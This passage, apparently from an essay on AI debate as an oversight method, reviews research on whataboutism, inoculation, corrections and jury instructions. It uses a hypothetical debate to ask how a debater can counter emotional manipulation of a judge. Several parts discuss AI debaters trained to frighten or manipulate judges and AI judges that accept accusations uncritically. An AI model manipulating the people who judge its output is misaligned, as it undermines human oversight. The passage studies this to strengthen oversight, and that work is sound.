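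Charging the United States with recent, similar misdeeds lowered approval of its conduct by 18 percentage points compared with no comment, and support for sanctions by 10. Charges of similar misdeeds from the 1930s, 40s and 50s lowered approval by 13 points and support for sanctions by 9. An unrelated charge, that American officials had tortured terrorism suspects, lowered approval by only 7 points and had no significant effect on support for sanctions. Participants gave less weight to the unrelated charge even though no one had told them it was a diversion.

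The accuser's identity made little difference. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia accused the United States and by 22 when Germany did. If Americans had judged the charge by its source, Russia's accusation should have had much less effect than an ally's. The results for Turkey were less consistent, perhaps because participants already knew about its role in the Syrian refugee crisis.

One likely reason is that every version of the charge came with a statement that experienced independent fact-checkers had confirmed it. Participants didn't have to trust Russia, so its motive for making the charge hardly mattered. But the researchers never presented the charge without that confirmation, so they can't say how much it contributed.

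### Calling the reply a distraction

In the 2022 experiment, an American spokesperson sometimes answered the charge of hypocrisy. One answer dismissed the charge as irrelevant and said that the other government was using it to distract from its own conduct. This is close to a bare call-out because it names the opponent's tactic without addressing what the opponent said. This answer made no clear difference in either scenario.

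Two other answers worked in the refugee scenario. The loss of approval was 11 points smaller when the spokesperson said that the United States had investigated the complaints about its own treatment of refugees and taken measures to improve it. The loss was 8 points smaller when the spokesperson said that the country gave more humanitarian aid than any other and had resettled more than 3.3 million refugees since 1975. Both answers also restored much of the support for sanctions. If the charge had lowered approval by about 18 points in this scenario, as it did on average in the first experiment, the admission would have neutralized roughly 0.6 of the loss and the statement about aid roughly 0.4.

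In the election scenario, none of the answers helped. The spokesperson said either that American interference had served to promote democracy or that the government had reviewed its policies and was committed to democratic values. The researchers suggest that Americans may find their government more credible on human rights than on national security. The election answers also gave the listener less evidence, since they described good intentions, while the refugee answers cited a record of aid or steps already taken. With only two scenarios, either explanation could be right.

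The charge of hypocrisy seems to have worked largely by damaging the critic's credibility. The researchers asked whether American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights, and estimated that doubts about this accounted for nearly a third of the lost approval. The estimate is uncertain, because people may have said they doubted the commitment because they already disapproved. Still, Bob could lose credibility in the same way. If he has told the judge a frightening story about the city going bankrupt and then accuses Alice of frightening people, she can quote his story back at him.

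### Giving the judge something to check

The experiments on whataboutism suggest that a judge can guard against the accuser's self-interest by giving weight to a call-out only if it quotes the words it objects to and gives a reason the judge can check. Bob's "Alice is manipulating you" does neither. He could instead say, "Alice asked you to picture a street 'with every lamp on the street dark'. The plan leaves every second lamp lit, so it would not create the street she described." The judge can find Alice's words in the transcript and compare them with the council's plan.

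Bayes' rule also explains why this helps. Suppose Bob accuses Alice in every debate, whether or not she is being manipulative, but always has to quote her and give a reason. When the judge checks, the reason holds up in 70 percent of the manipulative cases and 10 percent of the fair ones. If the judge starts out thinking manipulation is 50 percent likely, a reason that holds up raises that to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88 percent, and one that fails lowers it to 25 percent. Bob's eagerness to accuse no longer matters, because the judge relies on the result of the check rather than on the accusation.

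This assumes that the judge actually checks. The AI judges studied by Elasky and colleagues tended to treat a critic's disagreement as testimony. A judge who did that here would be back at 50 percent, since an accusation from an opponent who always accuses carries no information. It also assumes that a reason that passes the check shows manipulation, but Alice may have said "every lamp" by mistake. And Bob can quote her selectively, repeating "Who will see her?" and leaving out a figure on assaults in the next sentence, so the judge also has to read the text around the quote.

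## Warning an audience about emotional tactics in advance

A call-out comes after the appeal, when the judge may already be afraid or feel loyal to a side. A debater who speaks first could instead warn the judge that such an appeal is coming. Psychologists have tested a fuller form of this warning, called inoculation or prebunking, on tens of thousands of people, mostly with short videos and games about misinformation.

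### Threat, a weakened example and a refutation

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened virus so that it can resist the real one. He tested it on college students using cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone challenges them, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who have never had to defend a belief may have no answer when someone attacks it, and a weak attack beforehand gives them a chance to prepare one.

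An inoculation begins with a threat, a warning that someone is about to try to change the listener's mind. The review *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* describes this threat as motivational, because people who expect manipulation want to defend themselves against it. The listener then gets a weakened example of the attack and a refutation of it.

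If Bob spoke first in the street-light debate, he might say, "You may soon hear something meant to frighten you. It could be a story about one person on one dark street. You can't tell from a single scene how often anything bad happens there." These three sentences give the threat, the example and the refutation, in that order, while a warning like "Alice will try to manipulate you" leaves out the example and the refutation.

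McGuire's inoculations protected particular beliefs. To protect the judge against a particular claim, Bob has to guess what Alice will say and rebut it in advance: "You may hear that the whole street will be dark. Every second lamp will stay lit." If Alice talks about burglary instead, his warning doesn't help. Inoculation against a technique also covers claims that nobody predicted. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, prefer it because facts are often hard to establish and the same few techniques recur (the World Health Organization lists five).

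### A video about emotional language

Roozenbeek and colleagues worked with Google's Jigsaw unit to make five animated videos, each about one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video lasts about 90 seconds and contains all the parts of an inoculation. The examples are humorous and nonpolitical, to avoid making viewers defensive. A debater who warns the judge about a named opponent doesn't have that advantage.

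In the experiment on emotional language, 1,072 Americans watched either the video about that tactic or one about freezer burn, and then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral version of similar content and length, and each participant saw one of the two at random. Participants rated whether the post was manipulative, how confident they were about that, whether it was trustworthy and whether they would share it. For every measure except confidence, the researchers then calculated discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of manipulative posts and of neutral ones.

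They repeated the experiment a year later with 1,068 people. The table shows, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), how much better the viewers of the inoculation video did than the control group.

| Measure | First experiment | Repeat a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing manipulative posts | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Confidence about manipulative posts | 0.50 | not measured |
| Trusting neutral posts more than manipulative ones | 0.25 | 0.44 |
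| Preferring to share neutral posts | 0.21 | 0.34 |

An effect of 0.49 means the average viewer of the video recognized manipulation better than about 69 percent of the control group. Recognition was a main outcome in all of these experiments, but it mostly shows viewers had learned what the video taught. The ratings of trust and sharing come closer to measuring whether viewers also discounted the manipulative posts, and those effects were smaller. The questionnaire itself doesn't seem to have caused these smaller effects, since asking about trust and sharing before manipulation made no meaningful difference in the second experiment.

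These posts can't show whether viewers learned to tell manipulative emotion from fair emotion. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that emotional language isn't necessarily manipulative. They used sentiment analysis, which scores the emotion in a text, to confirm that the manipulative posts were emotional in the intended way and the neutral posts were not. A viewer who treated every emotional post as manipulative would therefore have scored well.

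Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran the videos on emotional language and false choices as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed some of these viewers a headline and asked which technique it contained, if any. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video.

The emotional-language video had a much smaller effect than in the laboratory. Its Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages, was 0.05, which is at most 2.5 percentage points. The video on false choices had an effect of 0.13, and the two videos together had an effect of 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. A smaller effect is unsurprising, because viewers usually answered many hours after the advertisement and had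 not agreed to take part in an experiment.

The emotional-language video improved answers on a headline about an old person's terrible hospital care and one about a "horrific" television show, but not on one about an airline whose kindness would "make you tear up". This might mean that people who learn to notice fear and outrage still miss an appeal to tenderness, though a single headline is weak evidence. Every headline in the YouTube test contained one of the two techniques, so the improvement could mean that viewers recognized emotional language or only that they had become readier to pick that answer.

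### Spotting the tactic without judging truth better

The manipulative posts in the laboratory were not always false, so the experiments did not test whether viewers became better at judging what is true. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, which reports five studies with 7,286 online participants. Two of the researchers who made the videos, Goldberg and Lewandowsky, also worked on these studies.

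Pennycook and colleagues based their headlines on real news, some true and some false, and varied whether each headline contained emotional manipulation. Participants who had watched an inoculation video about emotional manipulation were better at identifying it, as in the earlier research. But they were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones.

Someone can learn to recognize an emotional tactic and still be no better at judging truth. In the street light example, the headline "Heartbreaking: half our lamps go dark at midnight" is emotional but accurate, while "The council will switch off every lamp at midnight" is calm but false. A reader who has learned to distrust emotional wording might doubt the accurate headline and accept the false one. Spotting the emotional words would not tell them how many lamps will stay on.

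Participants got better at telling true from false when they received the inoculation video together with an accuracy prompt, which draws people's attention to whether content is accurate. As the paper's title indicates, neither the video nor the prompt was enough alone. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the prompt came before the video, and the researchers think people on social media tend to overlook accuracy.

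A debater who only names a tactic gives the judge roughly what the video gave these participants. The judge may agree that Alice tried to frighten people and be no closer to knowing whether the plan is dangerous. Bob could add a prompt of his own, such as "Set aside how that story made you feel and ask how many more assaults there would be," and he should have the evidence ready to answer it. In these studies the gain came from greater belief in true headlines, so a prompt like this may do more to increase the judge's belief in Bob's accurate figures than to weaken the effect of Alice's frightening story.

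The video alone might work better in other settings. Technique inoculation assumes that false news uses emotional manipulation more often than true news does. If so, people who notice the manipulation will avoid some falsehoods. Pennycook and colleagues varied emotion separately from truth, so noticing emotion could not help their participants in this way. Judges in an AI debate, unlike people scrolling through headlines, are also already told to look for the truth, and that instruction may work as an accuracy prompt. But if training rewards debaters for emotional appeals that win, the debater defending the right answer will learn to make them too, and emotion will be a poor guide to which side is right.

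People also have to apply the lesson when nobody is asking them about manipulation. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation against emotional manipulation by measuring engagement with posts. It reduced engagement in an artificial feed but not in one containing real tweets. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest that recognizing manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes in conversations with AI.

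### Discernment or blanket suspicion

An inoculated person who flags more false headlines may have become better at telling true from false, or may just call more headlines false. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting hits and false alarms. In the table, an invented reader sees 100 true headlines and 100 false ones. Calling a false headline false is a hit, and calling a true headline false is a false alarm.

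| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before inoculation | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| After, with better discernment | 80 | 20 | 160 |
| After, with more suspicion only | 80 | 40 | 140 |

Inoculation raised hits (false headlines correctly rejected) from 60 to 80 in both cases, so a study that reported only hits would count both as successes. But the suspicious reader was no more accurate overall, because they also rejected 20 more true headlines.

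The usual measure of discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve. The reader's d′ is about 1.1 before inoculation. It rises to about 1.7 if the reader gains discernment, but stays at about 1.1 if the reader becomes more suspicious instead. A general tendency to answer "false" is called response bias.

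In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used this method to reanalyze five papers about two online games. In Bad News, players pose as producers of fake news and use six techniques, including emotional language, to attract followers without losing credibility. Go Viral! is a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation that covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

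Because players had rated headlines on a seven-point scale, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could compute hits and false alarms at each point and combine them into one measure of discrimination. It runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Their measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, with higher numbers meaning a stronger tendency to call news false. The table shows some of their results. Where players took several tests after the game, the post-game figure is an average.

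| Group | People | Discrimination, before and after | Bias towards "false", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, first study | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, second study | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| Control group for that second study | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

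Players became more suspicious in all four cases, while their discrimination hardly changed. The paper's title slightly overstates these results, because discrimination did rise by a statistically significant amount in the 2019 data. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham call that rise almost negligible, and part of it may come from rating the same headlines twice. In the second Go Viral! study, the control group improved nearly as much as the players did.

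In a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues, a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. If a general warning makes a judge distrust both debaters, the judge may fall back on their initial belief, which favours Alice in the street-light debate.

Proponents of inoculation answered with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made participants better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more inclined to distrust everything.

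The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this analysis rigorous and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He hesitates mainly because the 33 experiments all come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood, combining them won't remove it. He also points to Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data in 2024 and found that inoculation made people more skeptical but no better at telling true information from false.

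Some of the disagreement may arise because studies asked participants to make different distinctions. Pennycook and colleagues note that earlier work mostly used invented posts that made no true or false claims, and asked people to identify techniques. People could get better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, without becoming more distrustful in general, and still get no better at telling truth from falsehood. If so, the meta-analysis supports using inoculation to help a judge recognize Alice's tactics, but is weaker evidence that the judge will reach the right verdict.

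An inoculation can also have a narrow effect. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements against climate action, by about 0.1 standard deviations. It did not change how well they judged true statements, which suggests that it did not make them suspicious of statements in general.

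### Facts without the warning

When an inoculation works, the forewarning may contribute less than the information that follows it. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately on claims of election fraud in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*. They prebunked particular claims, not a technique.

Their first experiment, with 3,772 Americans, took place shortly before the 2022 midterm elections. One group read a warning about false rumours and then articles in which a federal security agency explained how election officials protect ballots and voting machines. Another group read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claims that he lost the 2020 election because of fraud. These sources were credible because they spoke against their own party's interest. A third group read articles on subjects such as hiking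 and sauces.

In the third group, 71.8 percent said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 75.4 percent after prebunking and 76.1 percent after the correction from Republicans. The rise was larger among Republican participants, from 32.5 percent to 38.5 percent after prebunking and 43.8 percent after the correction. The correction had a larger effect on this question, while prebunking did more to reduce the belief that fraud had been common in 2020. Some of prebunking's effects on beliefs about fraud were still detectable in December, but almost none of the correction's effects were.

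A parallel experiment tested 2,949 Brazilians after the defeat of President Jair Bolsonaro, who had also made unfounded claims about fraud. Prebunking improved every measure and did better than statements by Bolsonaro's allies on most of them. Carey and colleagues suggest that the allies' statements, made just after the election, may have been less compelling than the American ones, which could draw on court rulings and a detailed report.

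Prebunking in both countries combined a warning with facts. In a January 2023 study of 2,030 Americans, Carey and colleagues gave some participants both the warning and the facts, and others only the same facts. The warning resembled an advance call-out because it told participants that "politically-motivated groups are using misleading tactics to confuse voters".

The facts significantly improved five of six measures of confidence in elections and beliefs about fraud when presented without the warning, but none when presented with it. The two versions differed significantly from each other on only one measure, so the results are better evidence that the warning added nothing than that it did harm.

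The results for specific false statements are clearer, because both versions reduced participants' belief in them. The table shows the average percentage of participants who considered such statements accurate.

| Participants | No prebunking | Facts with the warning | Facts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 19.5 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| Republicans | 41.3 | 24.4 | 19.7 |

Most of the reduction came from the facts. Among Republicans, the warning significantly weakened the facts' effect on belief in false claims. Carey and colleagues suggest that the warning made Republicans skeptical because most of them consider fact-checkers unfair. Listeners may also take "politically-motivated groups" to mean their own side. Most participants had probably heard claims of fraud long before the experiment, so it shows what a warning adds to facts but not how well a warning protects someone who has never heard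 the claim.

Inoculation can still work on people who are inclined to trust their own side. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) found that people considered misleading headlines more reliable when the headlines named a publisher from their own political side. After playing the game Bad News, they were better at recognizing misleading headlines as unreliable, whichever side the publisher was on. But the warning in the game did not criticize anyone's party or come from an opponent who would gain by persuading the players. If Bob tells the resident to beware of party appeals, the resident may take this as the Republicans seem to have taken the warning about fraud. Bob would probably do better to begin with the fact that every second lamp stays lit.

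### Warning first or answering second

A debater must speak before an emotional appeal to inoculate the judge against it. Suppose Bob opens the debate by predicting that Alice will tell a frightening story. If she does, the judge may recognize the tactic. But if she instead presents a careful table of nighttime assaults, the judge may conclude that Bob accused her falsely, and she can say so in her reply.

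Whether Bob's warning is worth the risk depends on how likely Alice is to make the appeal. Suppose, for illustration, that the warning lowers Alice's support by 4 points if she makes the appeal and lowers Bob's by 3 points if she doesn't. Bob then gains on average when 4p > 3(1 − p), where p is the probability that she makes it, so p must be above about 43 percent. Emotional appeals were rare in the COVID-19 debates of Rahman and colleagues, so a debater who routinely predicted them there would usually have been wrong. The prediction would be safer against an opponent whose training has rewarded such appeals.

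Alice also hears the warning, so she may drop the frightening story. The warning has then worked, but Bob looks mistaken. Or she may switch to an appeal he didn't mention, such as pity for residents who work at night. Bob could protect himself by making the warning conditional: "If either of us tells you a frightening story, ask for the figures." This applies to him too and accuses no one. But even a weakened example of an appeal can plant an idea. A judge who had been thinking about the council's budget may start to imagine a dark street because Bob described one.

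Bob's warning about charged language may also weaken his own accusations. *Effects of inoculation interventions on impressions of mock political candidates* reports 11 studies in which people learned about manipulative messages, including emotionally charged language, from videos or games. Accusations of misconduct then did less damage to all the fictional politicians they targeted, especially when it was unclear whether the accusations were true. "Alice is manipulating you" is also a charged accusation that the judge may find hard to verify, so a judge who took Bob's warning seriously may discount it.

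If Bob speaks second, he doesn't have to guess what Alice will say. He can quote her, explain what is wrong with her words and benefit from the second speaker's advantage found in sequential AI debates. But the judge has already heard the story about the daughter, so Bob can only warn about appeals Alice might make in later rounds. When both debaters write at the same time, each can warn the judge about the other in the opening round, but neither can yet know whether the warning is fair.

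Speaking second may not put Bob at much of a disadvantage. Carey and colleagues cite research in which inoculating people after they had seen false information still made them more resistant to it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe the direct comparisons as mixed, because corrections after a headline improved discernment more than warnings before it in one study and less in another.

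## Corrections and instructions to disregard after the appeal is heard

A debater who answers an appeal after the judge has heard it is asking the judge to disregard it. In psychological studies of false information, people often accept and remember a correction but still reason from the false information. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

### The warehouse fire

The best-known demonstration is in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), which adapted a story about a warehouse fire from research by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Two of Johnson and Seifert's conference papers describe experiments with the story in detail. In the first, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), 64 students at the University of Michigan read 13 short messages about the fire, one to a page, without turning back. In the fifth message, a storage closet held cans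 of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. A police investigator later reported that the closet had been empty. Some students read this correction in the next message and others in the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

The students then wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. After that they answered ten questions about facts in the story and ten that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two questions checked whether they had noticed a correction. A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers that assumed someone had carelessly stored paint and gas.

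Students gave an average of 3.5 such answers after reading the late correction and 4.0 after reading the immediate one, compared with 1.3 in the control group. More than 90 percent of the students who read a correction remembered it, and excluding the few who didn't gave the same pattern.

The result for the immediate correction is surprising because those students had almost no time to draw conclusions from the full closet. A reader who believes for several pages that the closet was full may use it to explain other parts of the story, and then fail to revise all of those conclusions. The immediate group learned about the explosions and the toxic fumes only after the correction, yet they seem to have gone back to the paint and gas to explain them. So Bob can't count on removing an appeal's influence just by replying at once.

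The first of the 1994 experiments was small but found a large effect, about 1.5 standard deviations according to Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023). Their paper, *I know It's false*, found the effect again with 44 French-speaking participants. It also discusses a result from Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) that is harder to interpret. The control group in that study never read the original claim but did read a correction mentioning "a closet reportedly containing" paint and gas. That group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read the claim. Perhaps the correction worked and everyone was guessing at likely causes, or perhaps mentioning the paint and gas was enough to suggest them, even in a sentence denying that they were there.

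If mentioning an appeal is enough to spread it, calling it out can spread it, just as warning about it in advance can. *The Implications of Corrections: Then Why Did You Mention It?*, by Bush, Johnson and Seifert, is about corrections that state a claim and deny it.

### Why another cause helps

According to one account, readers build a mental model of a story in which events have causes. Paint and gas explain the explosions and the fumes. If the closet was empty, the explosions and fumes are unexplained, and many readers prefer an explanation they know is wrong to having none.

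In the other account, the false claim stays in memory after the correction. A question about explosions brings the claim to mind automatically, but the reader has to make an effort to retrieve the correction. When that effort fails, or the correction comes to mind too weakly, the false claim shapes the answer. Someone can therefore remember the correction when asked about it directly but not think of it while explaining the fire.

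Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested whether remembering the paint and gas is enough to influence people's answers. Some of their 61 students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Of these students, 80 percent could later say what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.1 answers that involved such materials. Students who read that the materials were in the closet gave 3.9, or 3.4 if they also read a correction. The correction's neutralized share, N, was only about 0.2, and the difference between 3.9 and 3.4 could easily be due to chance. The paint and gas hardly influenced students' answers unless they could explain the fire.

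In a second experiment, some of the 81 students read a correction followed by evidence of arson: gasoline-soaked rags found in suspicious circumstances. The table shows the average number of answers of each kind.

| What students read | Answers assuming paint and gas | Answers assuming arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
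| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

If the last group is the baseline, N is about 0.1 for the plain correction and 0.8 for the correction with another cause. These figures are rough because the baseline group had a better explanation to turn to, which students given the plain correction lacked. Also, nobody read about both the arson and the paint without a correction, so the signs of arson might have lowered the number of paint-and-gas answers even if no one had said the closet was empty.

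Students given another cause still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as anyone else who had read about them. Only 75 percent of them remembered the correction, compared with 95 percent of those who read the correction alone. The groups were small, with about 20 people each, but these figures suggest that an audience can stop relying on a false claim without forgetting it or keeping its correction firmly in mind.

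This result favors the mental-model account but doesn't rule out the memory account, since rags soaked in gasoline are also easier to recall than an empty closet. On the mental-model account, Bob should fill the gap his correction leaves, while on the memory account, the organizers could remind the judge of the correction just before the verdict. A detailed explanation of the continued influence effect also helps somewhat. In Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang's *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who had read one relied less on the false information afterwards, but did not stop relying on it.

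### How much influence remains on average

The fire story seems to be an extreme case. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections removed nearly all of the misinformation's influence. The remaining effect was r = −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The fire story may have had a more lasting influence because the students reading it had nothing except paint and gas to explain the explosions.

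Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work against misinformation about science. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answer critics of their meta-analysis of attempts to debunk such misinformation.

Corrections also work better or worse than average under conditions that matter to a debater. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the misinformation. They worked worse when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction was delayed. Another meta-analysis, Walter and Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell*, found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief overall, but were less effective on politics than on health, and less effective against real misinformation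 than against claims invented for an experiment. Corrections that appealed to coherence worked better than fact-checks or appeals to a source's credibility.

Several of these conditions count against Bob. The resident's party opposes his plan, he isn't the source of the appeal, and Alice can repeat it every round. A rival is also a poor source for a correction. Ecker (2021) points out that even a retraction from a presumably credible police officer had no effect in the 1994 fire study. Bob could try to get the correction from Alice by asking, "How many more assaults a year do you expect?" If she admits that she has no figure, the judge hears it from the debater who told the frightening story. Bob should also ask soon. Delaying the correction made no difference in the fire experiment, but the delay lasted only a few pages.

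### When the false story is frightening

In *Terrorists brought down the plane!*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Apai (2011) tested whether a frightening claim has more influence after it is retracted than a dull one. Participants in three experiments read a report of an invented plane crash that first blamed either a terrorist attack or bad weather, then withdrew that cause and blamed a faulty fuel tank instead. Participants reported different feelings depending on the version they read, but the retracted terrorist attack influenced their later reasoning no more than the retracted bad weather did.

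This is encouraging for anyone who has to correct an alarming falsehood. But Ecker and colleagues deliberately studied the moderate emotion that news reports arouse, and an AI trained to frighten a particular judge might go further. Both versions also supplied another cause for the crash, the remedy that had worked in the fire story. The experiments measured how people explained the crash, and someone could correctly blame the fuel tank and still feel less inclined to fly.

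In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) measured that kind of leftover attitude in politics. In three experiments, people read damaging information about a candidate and then a correction. The correction changed what they believed, but they still viewed the candidate less favorably than if they had never read the damaging information. This effect, which Thorson calls a belief echo, appeared even when the correction came immediately.

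Thorson concludes that an echo, the effect a claim still has on attitudes after it is corrected, can arise automatically or through deliberation. A bad first impression may persist after the claim that caused it is discredited. Or a voter may reason that a politician accused of one thing has probably done something else wrong.

In a debate, an echo could make a correction look more successful than it was. Suppose Alice falsely claims that assaults doubled in the districts that tried dimming their lights, and her support rises from 50 to 62 percent. Bob produces the records, and every judge accepts that the claim was false. If the scare left some judges uneasy about dark streets, her support might fall only to 54 percent. A survey of their beliefs would suggest that the correction had worked completely, but N would be about 0.7.

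### Telling jurors to disregard what they heard

Courts regularly ask jurors to ignore something they have already heard. For example, a witness mentions inadmissible evidence, a lawyer objects, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. Unlike Bob, the judge has authority and doesn't gain from the verdict, so if people can discount information on request, they should be able to do it in court.

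Johnson and Seifert (1992) cite a 1983 study by Carretta and Moreland in which jurors could recall an instruction to disregard evidence but still let that evidence affect their judgments. Other researchers found the same when they asked people to disregard what they had learned about someone's kindness or about their success at a social task.

Emotion appears to make information harder to disregard. Edwards and Bryan (1997) found that when mock jurors were told to disregard information about a defendant, an emotional version biased them more than a neutral one. The task was different in the plane-crash experiments, whose results seem to conflict with this finding. Readers of the crash report learned that a claim was false and received another explanation. The jurors had no indication that the information was untrue, and they got nothing to replace it. A bare call-out resembles the instruction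 to the jurors, because a debater who says "Alice is trying to scare you" doesn't deny that the street might be dangerous.

A meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues (2006) found that inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and that a judge's instruction to disregard it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. This supports using a technique rebuttal over a bare call-out, because the rebuttal lets Bob explain what is wrong with judging the risk from one imagined walk home.

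Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence had more influence when one side contested it and the judge then admitted it. An objection draws attention to the evidence, and a ruling to admit it may sound like an endorsement. Similarly, if Bob objects to the story about the daughter and the resident decides that it was a fair point about safety, his objection may have made the story more persuasive.

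When the judge in an AI debate reads a finished transcript, an editor can remove a manipulative appeal before the judge sees it, which is often impossible in a courtroom. But the editor has to distinguish manipulative appeals to emotion from fair ones, and an editor who gets this wrong would remove evidence without the judge knowing.

### Facts and techniques, before or after

The order in which the judge hears an appeal and its answer may affect topic rebuttals and technique rebuttals differently. Vraga, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Testing the Effectiveness of Correction Placement and Type on Instagram* (2020), using the myth that carbon dioxide emissions are good because carbon dioxide is plant food.

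A correction based on facts explained that plants also need a comfortable temperature and a steady supply of water. A correction based on logic used a cartoon about eating ice cream to explain the fallacy of oversimplification. Participants saw either the myth alone or the myth with one of the corrections before or after it. The logic correction reduced belief in the myth in either position. The factual correction worked just as well when it came after the myth, but had no detectable effect when it came before. John Cook, one of the researchers, writes on his website Cranky Uncle that the myth cancelled out the facts when it came last, and stresses that this was a single study.

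The logic correction seemed to work partly by making the myth's source look less credible. Schmid and Betsch had found no similar change in how strong a science denier's arguments seemed. Participants in the Instagram study also thought the factual correction was more credible than the logic one, so explaining a technique may lose the speaker some trust even when it works.

*Combatting Climate Disinformation* (Christner, Merz and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 1,401 Germans and the same myth, and added a correction that combined facts and logic. People who saw only the myth rated their agreement with it at about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points lower the rating was with each correction.

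| Correction | After the myth | Before the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.69 | 0.28, not significant |
| Technique | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.32, not significant |

This is weak support for the earlier result. Only the technique correction worked significantly in both positions, but the 0.17-point difference between facts and technique before the myth is smaller than its likely error. Christner and colleagues tested directly whether the effect of order depended on the type of correction and found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.31). When the analysis accounted for participants' populist radical-right attitudes, the facts significantly reduced belief by 0.45 points even when they came first. All of the corrections also opened with the same factual headline, that human emissions can harm plants, so nobody saw a technique correction without facts.

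The evidence was clearer that corrections worked better after the myth than before it, whatever their type. This is encouraging for a debater who has to respond to an appeal, although the corrections came from a fact-checking organization rather than a rival who wanted to win. Populist radical-right attitudes made no detectable difference to how well the corrections worked, although people who held them believed the myth more to begin with.

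Christner and colleagues measured belief right after the posts. *Correction approaches and hashtag framing in addressing Mpox misinformation on Instagram* (2025), an experiment with 274 people, found that both fact-based and logic-based corrections still reduced misperceptions a day later. A judge who gives a verdict at the end of a debate needs the correction to last only minutes.

If the original result holds, it would matter most to a debater who cannot speak last. When Alice ends with her frightening scene, Bob's figures on assaults might lose their effect on the judge, while an explanation of why single scenes mislead might still help him. Because this difference is so uncertain, he has little reason to leave out the figures.

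### Discounting a feeling

Most of this research involves claims that can be identified as false. Alice's phrase "every lamp on the street dark" is such a claim, and Bob can correct it. But suppose she had accurately described a street with every second lamp off and then asked the judge to picture a daughter walking home. Bob would have no false claim to correct. He could still give a technique rebuttal, because *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* (Zanartu, Cook and colleagues, 2024) counts reliance on isolated examples as a fallacy recognizable from an argument's structure. Even if the resident agreed that one scene proves nothing, they might still be afraid.

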